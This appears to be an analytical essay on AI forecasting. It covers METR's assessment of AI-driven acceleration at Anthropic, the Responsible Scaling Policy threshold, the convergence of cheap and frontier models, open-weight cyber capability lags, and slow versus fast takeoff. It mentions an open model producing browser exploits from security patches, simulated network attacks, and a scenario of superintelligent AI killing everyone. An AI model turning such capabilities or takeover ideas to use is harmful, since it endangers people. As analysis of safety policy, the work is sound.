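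Researchers have proposed direct tests. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how many improvements they find. They also propose testing whether methods that work in small training runs work in large ones, though only a few companies have enough chips for the largest tests. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a fixed time to speed up the training of a small model, as in the NanoGPT contest, and recording when extra agents start to duplicate each other's work. This would separate the limits of parallel work from the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which historical data mix together.

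*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests an easier method, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much compute, or both. Their answers would be guesses, but they would give direct evidence about the labor exponent, which is 0.55 in Greenblatt's rule and one-third based on Ho and Whitfill's spending shares.

Companies could also publish how they divide research spending between salaries, experiments and running AI agents. The economists found no public figures for spending on agents, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by its internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If agents supply much of the labor, research effort is now growing much faster than staff numbers. Estimates of returns to research effort that divide software progress by staff growth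 would then be too high, unless software progress has sped up to match.

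## Has AI doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic?

Software progress seems to have sped up at Anthropic. On 5 November 2026 METR reported that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI probably accounted for most of the current gain. Within days, commentators described speed-ups by factors of 1.4, 1.9, 10 and 12. Some of these figures reflect different views of what happened at Anthropic, and others express the same view in different units. The factor of two matters because part of Anthropic's safety policy depends on it.

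### A threshold of two

One of the thresholds for dangerous AI ability in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the version of the policy that took effect in July 2026 sets two conditions for this threshold. Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities progress that is "twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate" from the period before AI helped much with AI research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI automating that research, rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

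Whether the pace has doubled can depend on how capability is measured and which periods are compared, and Cotra's summary specifies neither. If capability is measured in hours of time horizon, any steady exponential would pass the twofold threshold within months, because the hours gained per month double each time the horizon doubles. If it is measured by loss on a fixed sample of code, OpenAI easily passed the threshold in early 2026, when its pace rose about sevenfold.

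Two sensible measures of AI progress can disagree. Epoch AI found that progress on its public index sped up by 90 percent in 2024, while progress on METR's time horizon sped up by 40 percent. Someone using the index would have said the pace had nearly doubled.

The 2024 speed-up also shows why the policy needs its second condition. By Epoch AI's later figures, the pace of progress more than doubled, but the speed-up began when AI agents were still too weak to do much research.

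In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true factor plausibly exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

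METR had a point, because the gap between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5 percent and nobody can measure the pace of AI progress that precisely. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

By the autumn, Anthropic's filing to go public said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. Part of this disagreement may be about the word "expect", since a company that expects to reach a factor of two soon arguably meets the first condition today.

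### Eleven weeks of access

METR had already criticized Anthropic's evidence in May, when it reviewed the company's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). The report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and it did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially without fully automating it.

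METR's new assessment addresses that possibility. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR accepted free tokens but no payment. It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not request or receive access to the models.

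METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report, and that METR could disclose when Anthropic did so and whether a finding depended on what was missing. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish of Anthropic, who agreed with many of METR's conclusions, acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

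The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, a quantity that Cotra later had to infer. But publishing the material might not have ended the argument. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it.

METR also disclosed some limits on its independence. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

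Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Other accounts describe the baseline differently. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) compares the pace with a year earlier, and Cotra compares it with the previous twelve months. These baselines are equivalent only if progress was steady over the whole earlier period.

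### Where the 1.9 comes from

The main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the capability index. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's code and added its own tests. AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from the public dataset, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few results connect the internal and public data, so a model's AECI score is not directly comparable with its public score. Todd's best guess is that AECI contains more coding and agentic tasks, while progress in mathematics has more influence on the public index. Todd would watch AECI more closely because coding skills matter more for speeding up AI research.

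In METR's main analysis, AECI scores since October 2025 rose 1.9 times as fast as before. The recent trend is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier pace of about 15. Anthropic therefore made about as much progress per year as it would have made in two years at the earlier pace. METR and others got different ratios when they changed the analysis.

| Analysis | Recent pace divided by earlier pace |
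| --- | --- |
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Before adding the latest unreleased models | About 1.7 |
| METR's other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| One-time jump at Claude Mythos, then a new slope | 1.6 to 1.7 |
| April 2026 fit, with the change placed at Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.3 |

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives the same range of 1.1 to 2.9 and the same 1.4 for all developers. The 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes from changing the analysis, particularly the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

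METR offers two possible explanations for the lower ratio for all developers. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would make its later rise look too steep. Or other companies may have tuned their models more closely to benchmarks, which would inflate the scores that Anthropic's models had to overtake. In the first case Anthropic's speed-up is smaller than 1.9, and in the second the comparison with other companies is misleading. The internal and public data share few results, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

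The 4.3 ratio depends heavily on one model. In April, a fit that placed the change at Opus 4.6 had the index rising 67 points a year instead of 16, largely because Claude Mythos Preview scored so well two months after Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the old trend, or about five months of progress at the old pace of 13.6 points a year. The next model, Opus 4.7, scored only about one point above the old trend.

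That pattern could mean that Anthropic made one big jump and then went back to its usual pace. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone fit this reading but thinks the unreleased ones rule it out. METR also found a lasting change more plausible once it included them. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, tested a combination of a jump and a lasting change by having Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart. With a jump at Mythos, the new slope was 1.63 times the old one if it started right away and 1.69 times if it started ten weeks later. dprkay suspects that the factor was about 1.5 for much of 2026 and has only recently reached two.

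The date assigned to each model also matters. For a model that Anthropic never released, METR used the day most employees got access. At 29 points a year, moving that date by a month is equivalent to 2.4 points, which is more than the gap between some neighboring models on the chart.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labor

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version, argues that a doubling of the pace of progress implies a much larger speed-up of researchers. The argument measures progress in effective compute. Training compute did not grow faster than before, so better algorithms must have supplied all the extra progress.

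Suppose that algorithms normally provide a share *s* of the growth in effective compute, measured logarithmically. To make total progress *m* times as fast while compute growth stays the same, algorithms must improve faster by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)/*s*.

For *m* = 2, this is 3 if algorithms provide half of progress and 2.5 if they provide two-thirds. Cotra's estimate is 2.5 to 3, widened to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's contribution to it are uncertain.

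Researchers also need compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that labor and experimental compute are equally important, so the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labor. Making progress two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labor. Finally, faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so a company needs more and more labor just to keep up the new pace. Allowing for this, Cotra guesses that labor must now be sped up about tenfold.

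The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Unit | Speed-up | Assumption | With the assumption changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall progress | 2 | The index measures the pace of progress | 1.4 with all developers' models |
| Algorithmic progress | 2 to 3 | Algorithms provide half to two-thirds of progress | 3.5 if they provide 40% |
| Labor, at the start | 4 to 9 | Labor and experimental compute matter equally | 8 to 27 if labor's exponent is one-third |
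| Labor, now | About 10 | The faster pace has lasted several months | 4 to 9 if it has only just begun |

The 40 percent corresponds to algorithms improving threefold a year and compute growing fivefold. Ho and Whitfill infer the exponent of one-third from spending. With that exponent, labor must speed up by the cube of the algorithmic speed-up instead of the square. Greenblatt, who helped Cotra with the modeling, has used an exponent of 0.55, which gives a required labor speed-up of 3.5 to 7.4 times.

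The final step is easy to check in a simple case. Suppose that algorithms used to improve threefold a year, that they now improve twice as fast, and that software has doubled once for each doubling of research effort. After *t* years, the software is 3^*t* times better than it would have been at the old pace, and further improvements are harder to find in the same proportion. Effort rises with the square root of labor, so the required speed-up of labor is

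4 × 9^*t*.

To keep the pace from falling, the researchers' speed-up would have to be at least 4 at the start, 10 after five months and 36 after a year. If algorithms are improving three times as fast instead of twice, it would have to be at least 9 at the start and about 56 after five months. By this calculation, Cotra's figure of 10 is near the low end of what Cotra's own range implies.

Cotra stresses that the tenfold figure is a serial speed-up, and doubts that Anthropic could have matched it by hiring any number of people.

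In October, Anthropic staff said in informal Slack polls that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to 10, but the agreement adds little because 10 is itself a rough guess. METR regarded the polls, in which employees voted with emoji reactions, as very loose evidence. It had warned in its May review that similar surveys rarely get well-calibrated answers.

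A measure based on merged code suggests a smaller speed-up. Kwa (2026) estimated it at about 2.5-fold, using code merged in the second quarter of 2026. Under Cotra's assumptions, with no allowance for ideas getting harder to find, that would make algorithmic progress about 1.6 times as fast and overall progress 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast. The overall figure is close to METR's for all developers and just above the speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 that, according to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected for 2026.

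The 2.5 and the 10 are both serial speed-ups of researchers, so a difference in units doesn't explain the gap. Some of the gap could be real growth between spring and October, but if both figures were right, the speed-up would have quadrupled in about five months. It is more likely that one or both are far off, because Kwa's estimate depends on what a line of code is worth and Cotra's on a chain of three assumptions.

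### How much of it is due to AI?

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, 80 percent of the increase is 0.72, so AI's contribution alone would bring the pace to about 1.7 times. That falls short of the policy's second condition if AI must account for a full doubling by itself, but 80 percent is enough if AI need only be the main plausible cause of a doubling. On the same basis, Cotra's conversion gives a lower starting speed-up of labor, between 4.3 and 6, or between 2.2 and 2.7 with the all-developer figure of 1.4.

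Interviews with staff gave mixed evidence. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI had led them to try far more. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. dprkay counted two mentions of hiring among the 11 researchers METR quoted, and noticed that another researcher favored a non-AI explanation that was redacted. According to METR, AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described early signs that it might soon.

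The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024). Progress in the industry's best models sped up in 2024 because OpenAI's progress did, with the arrival of the first reasoning models. Anthropic's progress did not speed up until late 2025, when it did so by a similar factor of about two, and this change is visible on the public index without any internal data. Under this explanation, each company sped up once, rather than the industry's best models speeding up twice. Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

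This fits METR's view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. It also fits METR's finding about compute, because a company can get more from reinforcement learning without growing its total compute any faster, either by improving its methods or by moving compute from other stages of training. METR's claim about AI is mainly about why the pace was still high in October 2026, and METR saw non-public data on each stage of training. On the public evidence alone, nostalgebraist's explanation is at least as good as METR's.

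More time should help separate the two explanations. After its 2024 speed-up, OpenAI's trend was roughly a straight line. If Anthropic's speed-up has the same cause, its index should also keep rising at a constant pace. If AI is doing more and more of the research, the slope should keep increasing, unless ideas getting harder to find cancels the effect. dprkay's guess that progress was 1.5 times as fast for most of 2026 and twice as fast more recently would favor the AI explanation, but dprkay also warns that the pattern may be noise.

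### Disagreements that a shared unit would leave

Some of the dispute would disappear if everyone used AECI with a baseline of March 2024 to October 2025. Nobody would compare the 12 from the Slack polls with METR's 1.9, because the first describes employees' own work and the second describes the company's models. The argument over Anthropic's August statement would only be about rounding and how to report an uncertain number.

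People would still disagree about what caused the new pace, because an index measures how fast scores rise, not why they rise. They would also still disagree about whether the pace will last.

Another dispute is whether the index measures the pace of the work that matters. METR limits its claim to well-specified tasks and warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. Naam found slow growth in OpenAI's internal data, which is a stronger reason for the same doubt. It doesn't refute METR's finding, because Naam had hardly any comparable data from Anthropic, whose models might be further ahead. Naam calls it irresponsible for a company that expects to meet the threshold soon to withhold the evidence.

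Time horizons offer a rough check. If the logarithm of the horizon rises in proportion to the index, doubling the pace on the index should halve the horizon's doubling time. METR's doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023, and the reported recent figure is 3.6 months, or about 110 days, a speed-up of only 1.2 times. This speed-up is closer to 1.4 than to 1.9, but it is weak evidence about Anthropic specifically because it covers all developers and the longest horizons are unreliable.

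The largest disagreement is about what happens next. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year, and Mowshowitz reads the evidence similarly. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but the details about bottlenecks are redacted.

Cotra's conversion also suggests that going from twice the old pace to four times would take Anthropic about five times as much labor as the first doubling, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. If compute grows as before, algorithms would have to improve 5.5 to 7 times as fast as they used to, rather than the 2.5 to 3 times needed for the first doubling. By the square rule, labor would have to speed up by a factor of 30 to 49, rather than 6 to 9. Better models might supply that much labor quickly, and Cotra expects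 researchers to speed up more and more as models improve. But the public evidence doesn't yet show how much extra labor each improvement in the models brings.

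## Will cheap models catch up with the most expensive ones?

If Anthropic or another leading company speeds up, its rivals may still follow closely, because better chips and shared methods let them build similar models for less. Forecasts about regulation and competition between countries depend on whether advanced abilities will stay with the few companies that can afford the largest training runs. In a July 2026 paper, Fogelson and colleagues prove that whether rivals catch up in the long run can depend entirely on the measure. Two developers can converge on one measure and move apart forever on another measure of the same ability.

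### One budget stays flat and the other triples

In the paper's setup, two developers start with equal effective compute. One spends the same amount on training every year, and the other triples its spending every year. Each year, both get chips that do 1.36 times as much computation per dollar, and better algorithms and data that multiply effective compute by 2.8. The first developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.8-fold a year, and the second's grows 11.4-fold. After ten years, the first has about 650,000 times as much effective compute as it started with, and the second has 59,000 times as much as the first.

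*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) compares the losses of two developers, one with a growing budget and one with a fixed budget. Because the reducible loss falls only as a small power of compute, the advantage of the growing budget peaks a little over three years after the budgets diverge and then shrinks. For a developer that has kept to GPT-2's 2019 budget of $25,000 to $50,000, the peak would have come in the early to mid 2020s. Under the flatter scaling law of 2020, the advantage would take about ten years to peak.

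The early data were mixed. Models that cost 50 cents to a dollar per million tokens quickly closed in on the best models. But when Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson compared models by number of parameters, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap looked constant or growing.

### Which gaps close

Fogelson and colleagues extend the argument from loss to any measure of performance. Let *P*(*C*) be the score that a developer gets with effective compute *C*, and suppose that more compute never lowers it. If two developers start at *C*₀ and their compute grows by factors of *a* and *b* a year, with *b* the larger, the gap between them after *t* years is

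*P*(*b*^*t* × *C*₀) − *P*(*a*^*t* × *C*₀).

If the measure has an upper limit, the gap between cheap and expensive models always shrinks to zero, because both scores keep rising toward the same maximum. Faster growth in spending gets a developer to that maximum sooner, but it doesn't stop the gap from closing.

Measures without an upper limit are less simple. If the score is ln *C*, the gap is *t* × ln(*b*/*a*), which grows by the same amount every year. Taking the logarithm again gives a score of ln(ln *C*). After many years the starting compute hardly matters, and the gap approaches

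ln(*t* × ln *b*) − ln(*t* × ln *a*) = ln(ln *b*/ln *a*).

The time *t* cancels out, so the gap settles at a constant, 0.6 for the growth rates above. On a measure with no upper limit, the fixed budget catches up only if the measure grows more slowly than log log of compute, provided that its growth is reasonably regular.

Hardly any measure grows as slowly as ln(ln *C*), which rises by only 0.69 when compute increases from 10^24 to 10^48 FLOP. So a forecaster can usually just ask whether the measure has a ceiling. Cheap models catch up on the same measures if compute grows as a power of time instead of exponentially, but it takes longer.

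### The same ability, measured twice

Many measures that have a limit can be restated as measures that don't. An error rate can't fall below zero, for example, but the number of nines of reliability can rise forever. A model that succeeds 90 percent of the time has one nine, and one that succeeds 99.9 percent of the time has three. Suppose that both developers start with a model that fails one time in ten, and that the error rate, like the reducible loss, halves with every 90-fold increase in compute.

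| Years | Error rate, fixed budget | Error rate, growing budget | Gap in percentage points | Gap in nines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 3.5 | 4.9% | 2.7% | 2.2 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 1.3% | 0.23% | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 0.16% | 0.006% | 0.16 | 1.5 |

The gap between the cheap and expensive models peaks after three and a half years and then shrinks if measured in percentage points, but it keeps growing if measured in nines. Which measure matters depends on how much someone uses the model. After 20 years, a person who gives it a hundred tasks a day would see a failure about once a week with the cheap model and almost never with the expensive one. A company that runs ten million tasks a day would see about 16,000 failures a day with the cheap model and 550 with the expensive one.

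Progress in games can also be measured by either strength or win rate. In a standard model, a player with strength *x* beats one with strength *y* with probability *x*/(*x* + *y*). Strength has no ceiling, and in several board games it has grown as a power of compute. But against a fixed opponent of strength 1, a program of strength 99 wins 99 percent of its games and one of strength 9,999 wins 99.99 percent. Someone who only wants to beat human chess champions can do it with any cheap smartphone, so a better program wouldn't help them.

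For the time horizon, Fogelson and colleagues start from METR's original doubling time of seven months and assume that the two developers were level when GPT-4 came out. The developer with the fixed budget then follows the same path at 55 percent of the speed, so its models' time horizon doubles about every 13 months. The table applies their formulas. They call such results stylized estimates, not forecasts.

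| Years after GPT-4 | Horizon, fixed budget | Horizon, growing budget | Success on one-hour tasks, fixed budget | Success on one-hour tasks, growing budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6 minutes | 6 minutes | 12% | 12% |
| 3 | 42 minutes | 3.5 hours | 42% | 75% |
| 5 | 2.6 hours | 37 hours | 69% | 96% |
| 10 | 67 hours | 14,000 hours | 97% | 99.97% |

Which columns matter depends on the user's needs, as the paper's two software engineers show. For the engineer who checks the code regularly, say after every hour of work, the cheap model is nearly as good after ten years, so paying more would make little sense. For the engineer who delegates long tasks, the difference is between 67 hours and 14,000 hours, or about a week and a half of work and seven years.

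The choice also matters for safety. On a fixed set of tests, the rate at which a model misbehaves can't fall below zero, so cheap and expensive models converge. But a more capable model can do more damage each time it misbehaves. If the misbehavior rate of models on the growing budget fell by about 31 percent a year, like the error rate in the first table, and the harm per incident doubled every year, expected harm would rise 37 percent a year.

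### How many months behind?

Another way to measure a gap is by the lag, the time since the leader was at the follower's current level. A change of scale doesn't affect the lag, so it doesn't matter whether the measure has a ceiling. In the time-horizon example, the lag is 16 months after three years, 27 months after five years, and four and a half years after ten years, whether it is calculated from the horizon or the success rate. After ten years, the fixed-budget developer is less than three percentage points behind on one-hour tasks but further behind in time than ever.

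Evidence on lags comes mainly from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Most of the leading ones are Chinese, and their developers have far less compute than the American leaders. Epoch AI put the average lag on its capability index at three months in October 2025, and at four months, or 8 index points, for January to May 2026. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, gaining 8 points should take about seven months. The measured lag can be shorter because leading models improve in jumps. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, and its lag is measured from Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model that had scored 153.5 five months earlier.

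Developers of open models have resembled the fixed-budget developer more closely than one might expect. In Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek's R1 of May 2025 took about 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and Kimi K2.5, released eight months later, took 5.8 × 10^24. Kimi K2.5 scored six points higher, at 148.2 compared with 142.2. Over roughly the same period, OpenAI's best score rose by about seven points, from o3 to GPT-5.2 Pro. In the example, the fixed-budget developer falls more than three months further behind over eight months, and these open models did not obviously lose that much ground. They may have learned from the leaders' models through distillation, which the example leaves out.

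The measured lag also depends on the tests used. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), evaluated the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek had reported, the model was about level with models released two months earlier. On CAISI's own suite, which includes private tests, it was eight months behind. It scored 96 or 97 percent on three mathematics contests, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96 to 100. On a private programming test, it scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. The mathematics tests are saturated, so someone who looked only at them would have thought the model had caught up.

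The LessWrong post *how far behind are open models* found a similar split across 17 benchmarks. It measures the time between a closed model passing a given score on a benchmark and an open model doing the same. Open models were 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Open developers may have trained on public test questions or very similar ones. Part of the difference could also arise because testers often run open models through outside providers to keep private questions secret, and those providers sometimes serve the models badly.

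The post dates each lag to when the open model caught up. This allows a fair comparison with earlier years, but forecasters usually want to know how long today's best closed model will stay ahead, which nobody can measure until an open model matches it. By the post's measure, the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge by usefulness and see the opposite trend. They say that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, open models from the summer of 2026, can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that drove Anthropic's growth.

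Extrapolations of the lag vary just as widely. In June 2026, Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* fitted a line to the lag on one benchmark and found that it would reach zero on 3 December. Doubleword warned against relying on a single benchmark, and across 18 benchmarks the average lag was flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights a month earlier. The model had not changed, but the lag grows every day until the next open release.

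Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates from METR's data that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months, which means that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long. It also estimates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. That forecast contradicts the growing lag in the LessWrong post, and it relies on METR's sparse data on long tasks, where small errors in a doubling time matter a great deal.

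### What the theorems leave out

The results of Fogelson and colleagues concern the very long run. On a measure with a ceiling, the growing budget gains a lead before losing it, and a government or company may care most about the years when that lead exists. In the time-horizon example, the gap on one-hour tasks reaches 34 percentage points after three and a half years and is still 27 points after five.

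Winner-takes-all markets don't fit the theorems, because the reward depends on who is ahead, not by how much. If a government gives a contract to the highest-scoring model, a developer that leads by a hundredth of a point gets the whole contract. Direct competition can have the same effect. Suppose a program's playing strength grows as the square root of its compute. After ten years, the program with the growing budget is 243 times as strong as the one with the fixed budget and wins more than 99 percent of their games, even though both beat every human.

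The setup also assumes that everyone benefits from better methods, but companies keep many of theirs secret, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's assessment. Suppose half of the yearly gain from algorithms, measured logarithmically, stayed secret. In the error-rate example, the fixed-budget developer would then need 18 years instead of 11 to cut its failures from 10 percent to 1 percent, while the developer with the growing budget needs six. The gap on a limited measure would still close, as long as some shared progress continued.

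The gap could also narrow if revenue doesn't keep up with a budget that triples every year, because the leader's spending will then slow. The time horizon has no ceiling in principle, but existing models gain little from more run-time compute after a certain point, so a rival that can't afford long runs may lose little.

### Export controls and dangerous abilities

Export controls on chips are meant to slow a rival's growth in compute. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that, for an ability with a ceiling, controls delay the rival. At the paper's growth rates, a developer with a fixed budget takes about nine years to reach a level that a developer with a growing budget reaches in five. If controls also denied the fixed-budget developer all improvements in chips, so that only its algorithms got better, it would take almost twelve. Controls can preserve a lead indefinitely only where people value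 further improvement without limit, as with ever longer tasks. A forecaster who says that controls will "work" therefore needs to name the ability and say whether the goal is to gain time or to stay ahead.

Many dangerous abilities resemble the limited case, because most of the harm may become possible once a model passes a threshold, such as reliably helping a novice through the key steps of making a weapon. Improving the model further adds comparatively little, so a lead at the frontier doesn't protect anyone for long once cheaper models cross the threshold too. Fogelson and colleagues caution that other quantities, such as how many targets an attacker can reach or how well an attack adapts to defenders, may have no ceiling.

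For threshold abilities, the lag is the most useful unit because it gives defenders a rough deadline. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) calls this lag preparation time in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It found that the best open models of mid-2026 matched closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 was 4 months behind on narrow tasks and almost 7 on long simulated attacks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put it about 4 months behind on cyber tasks and 6 months behind overall. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a cyber lag of 6 to 7 months for its successor, GLM-5.3. These figures don't show whether the lag is shrinking, because both the tests and the models differ.

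The deadline also depends on the threshold chosen. In July 2026, the two government institutes tested Kimi K3 and reported results for several levels of success in their joint *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest models, so it had already caught up if the threshold is completing the attack at least once. But in tests on 41 software flaws, K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the most capable models did so for 20 flaws on average.

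By October, an open model could do at least one kind of damaging work cheaply. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 for each of six releases. Developers of closed models can monitor such use and block it, but nobody can withdraw open weights once people have downloaded them. Forecasting when an open model will cross a dangerous threshold therefore also means forecasting when that safeguard will stop working.

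## Telling a dispute about units from a dispute about facts

Two forecasters may agree about every test result and still disagree about whether open models have nearly caught up or are falling further behind, only because they quote different measures. Four steps help to show whether two forecasters disagree about anything besides the measure.

1. Restate both forecasts in one unit. If they now give the same dates and quantities, the two sides disagree only about words.
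2. Check whether the conclusions survive an order-preserving change of scale. Rankings, dates and lags survive, but the size of a step usually doesn't, and neither does a claim that progress is speeding up.
3. Ask what observation the two sides would bet on differently. If there is none, more evidence won't help.
4. Ask how each side tied its threshold to its unit. Two forecasters can extend the same trend and still disagree about what happens when it reaches a given value.

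A claim can fail the second step and still be worth making. For example, "twice as many hours" depends on the scale, but people buy labor by the hour. The forecaster then has to argue that hours matter in themselves, not as a stand-in for ability.

Some disputes are only about units. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, calculates that GPT-5 could handle tasks 5,400 times "harder" than GPT-2 could, since GPT-5 could finish tasks of around three hours and GPT-2 managed about two seconds. A skeptic might answer that AI had advanced by only 12.4 doublings. Both are describing the same change, and both would name the same date for a 40-hour horizon, so neither could win a bet against the other. They would disagree about facts if the skeptic said that success on such tasks is weak evidence of how well a model would do ordinary jobs. Lee shares that worry, because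 workplace tasks blend into one another, goals change during a project, and people often disagree about whether someone did the work well.

### Slow and fast takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from being useful to being far more capable than people. In 2018 Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI, proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19 percent a year, compared with roughly 3 percent in recent times. Christiano expected a slow takeoff because he thought AI that could produce 50 percent annual growth would probably come years before AI that could produce 100 percent.

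Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed. In his chat with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), he expects growth to stay near 5 percent a year until a superintelligent AI kills everyone within seconds. Both views can be stated as growth rates, and those rates are far apart.

One disagreement in the transcript is only about units. Christiano had written that slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner. Yudkowsky called this disingenuous, since people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large impacts later, counting from 2021. Suppose one forecaster expects AI to transform the economy in 2034 and superintelligence to arrive in 2040, while another expects both in 2030. The first forecaster expects the transformation four years later by the calendar, but six years earlier relative to superintelligence.

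Christiano's forecast is fairly robust to a change of scale. If AI's influence grew as the square of output, influence would double whenever output rose by a factor of 1.41. A four-year doubling of influence would then be an eight-year doubling of output, and a one-year doubling of influence would be a two-year doubling of output. Christiano expected those output doublings to come in the same order.

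The definition is also fragile in another way. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes a world in which AI improves gradually but hardly affects the economy until it is about to transform it, so takeoff is slow in technology and fast in output. A reply in its discussion treats world output as AI output plus human output and assumes that AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling then begins when AI produces as much as people do. World output has slightly more than doubled over the previous four years, so takeoff only just counts as slow. The table repeats the calculation for other rates, with human output growing 3 percent a year.

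| Yearly growth of AI output | AI's share of output when the first one-year doubling begins | Growth of world output over the four years before | Takeoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5-fold | 66% | 3.1-fold | Slow |
| 3-fold | 49% | 2.2-fold | Slow |
| 3.5-fold | 39% | 1.8-fold | Fast |
| 10-fold | 11% | 1.3-fold | Fast |

The definition's threshold is about 3.2-fold growth, so two people who expect 3-fold and 3.5-fold growth would disagree about whether it will be met while agreeing about nearly everything else.

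Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree enough that they would bet differently on growth statistics, but the bet is lopsided. Several years of AI-driven growth at 10 percent would be strong evidence against Yudkowsky's view. Growth of 3 percent would be only weak evidence against Christiano's until very powerful AI exists, and on Yudkowsky's account nobody would be alive by then to settle the bet.

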